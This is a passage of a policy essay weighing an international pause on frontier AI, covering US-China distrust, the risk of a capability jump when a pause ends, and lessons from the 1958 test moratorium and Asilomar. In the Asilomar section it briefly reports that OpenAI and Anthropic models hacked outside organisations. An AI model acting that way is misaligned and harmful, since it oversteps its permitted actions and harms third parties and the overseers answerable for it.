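Some people in both America and China expect any limit to be a trick. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century and fear a deal that would leave China permanently in second place. Some also suspect requests for safety data are attempts to steal Chinese technology.

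The Fudan researchers are similarly suspicious of Anthropic. Scientific American reports that on 4 June 2026 the company called for the world to have a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. It had filed confidentially to go public three days earlier, and it released two new models five days later. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but a warning that benefits a company can still be true. Anthropic had said that a pause by one company would achieve much less, so releasing new models did not contradict its proposal.

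Americans have their own suspicions. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open models, and Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. An AI agreement could also collapse over an unrelated dispute. American diplomats complain that China ended climate talks in 2022 because the politician Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem with Russia, which suspended its part in the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 2023 and gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

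A paper from Tsinghua University treats this lack of trust as the main obstacle and recommends small steps instead of a grand bargain. Small steps would limit the damage from cheating, but they would not settle the deeper Chinese objection that a freeze at current levels would preserve any American lead. The Antarctic Treaty dealt with a similar problem by protecting the rights of both superpowers equally. A ceiling on computing power that forced American companies to cut back first might reassure Beijing, but it would be difficult to win support for it in Washington.

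### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Other critics think a pause would do more harm than good. The Fudan paper cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that current models understand too little about the physical world to improve themselves without limit, and Gary Marcus, who says Anthropic's evidence shows only faster programming under human supervision. If they are right, a pause would delay useful products to prevent something that is still far off. But AI has continued to improve quickly since they wrote. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. This trend makes waiting for certainty riskier, though it does not prove that AI can run a laboratory alone.

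Axios reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presents widely available AI as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. A pause could help today's leaders keep control, especially if they wrote the rules.

Another argument is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in the size of models when it ends. Chips would keep improving while developers were not allowed to train larger models, and companies could then use all the extra computing power at once. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year. Without a pause, the developer could train models with two, four and then eight times today's computing power, and people could study each one before the next arrived. After a three-year pause, the developer could go straight to eight times. The termination shock feared in geoengineering is a similar risk.

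The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is good evidence for the argument. It stopped explosions but not preparations, and soon after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it set off the largest bomb in history. The land speed record is another possible example. It rose little between 1939 and 1963, partly because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars, and within two years the record jumped almost to its earlier trend.

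There are few clear examples of a pause leading to a burst of dangerous work once it ends. The recombinant DNA pause did not, because safety rules replaced it. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely on a fixed day. A long pause on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, and so the money for improving them. If affordable computing power grew by 25 per cent a year instead of doubling each year, it would only about double in three years.

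The expected jump in AI capabilities after a pause therefore depends on what the pause covers. The jump would be largest if the pause halted large training runs but let companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms. Governments could reduce the danger by raising a ceiling on training runs in stages or by limiting chip production, which two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review include. A ban on research would also slow improvements in algorithms, but inspectors would find it harder to check than any other part of a treaty.

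### Asilomar when companies pay for the research

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. The companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Biologists in the 1970s similarly stopped certain experiments, improved containment and started again. Vermeer calls Asilomar a widely admired success and thinks its methods might suit AI that is easy to obtain but dangerous.

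The biologists, however, stopped together and agreed on shared rules, whereas each AI company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer a general slowdown but fears losing ground if it slows alone. Competition law adds to the problem, because rival companies may break it by agreeing to hold back products. That may be why Anthropic has called for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinating the pace of AI development.

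Academic biologists also had to publish to get credit, but a company can profit from a discovery without telling anyone. The National Institutes of Health could cut off grants to researchers who broke its rules, while investors in an AI company would probably reward it for getting ahead. Even those rules had limited force once there was money to be made, and researchers broke them during the race to copy the insulin gene. The biotechnology industry was barely a year old then, whereas the AI industry is already among the most valuable in the world.

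Governments could take the funder's place, and they have stronger powers than the National Institutes of Health had. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans. The US government could use similar powers to enforce safety rules that companies had drawn up together, which would give an AI version of Asilomar the penalties that the original pause lacked. But the June order was meant to keep the models away from foreigners, and it did not slow the training of the next ones.
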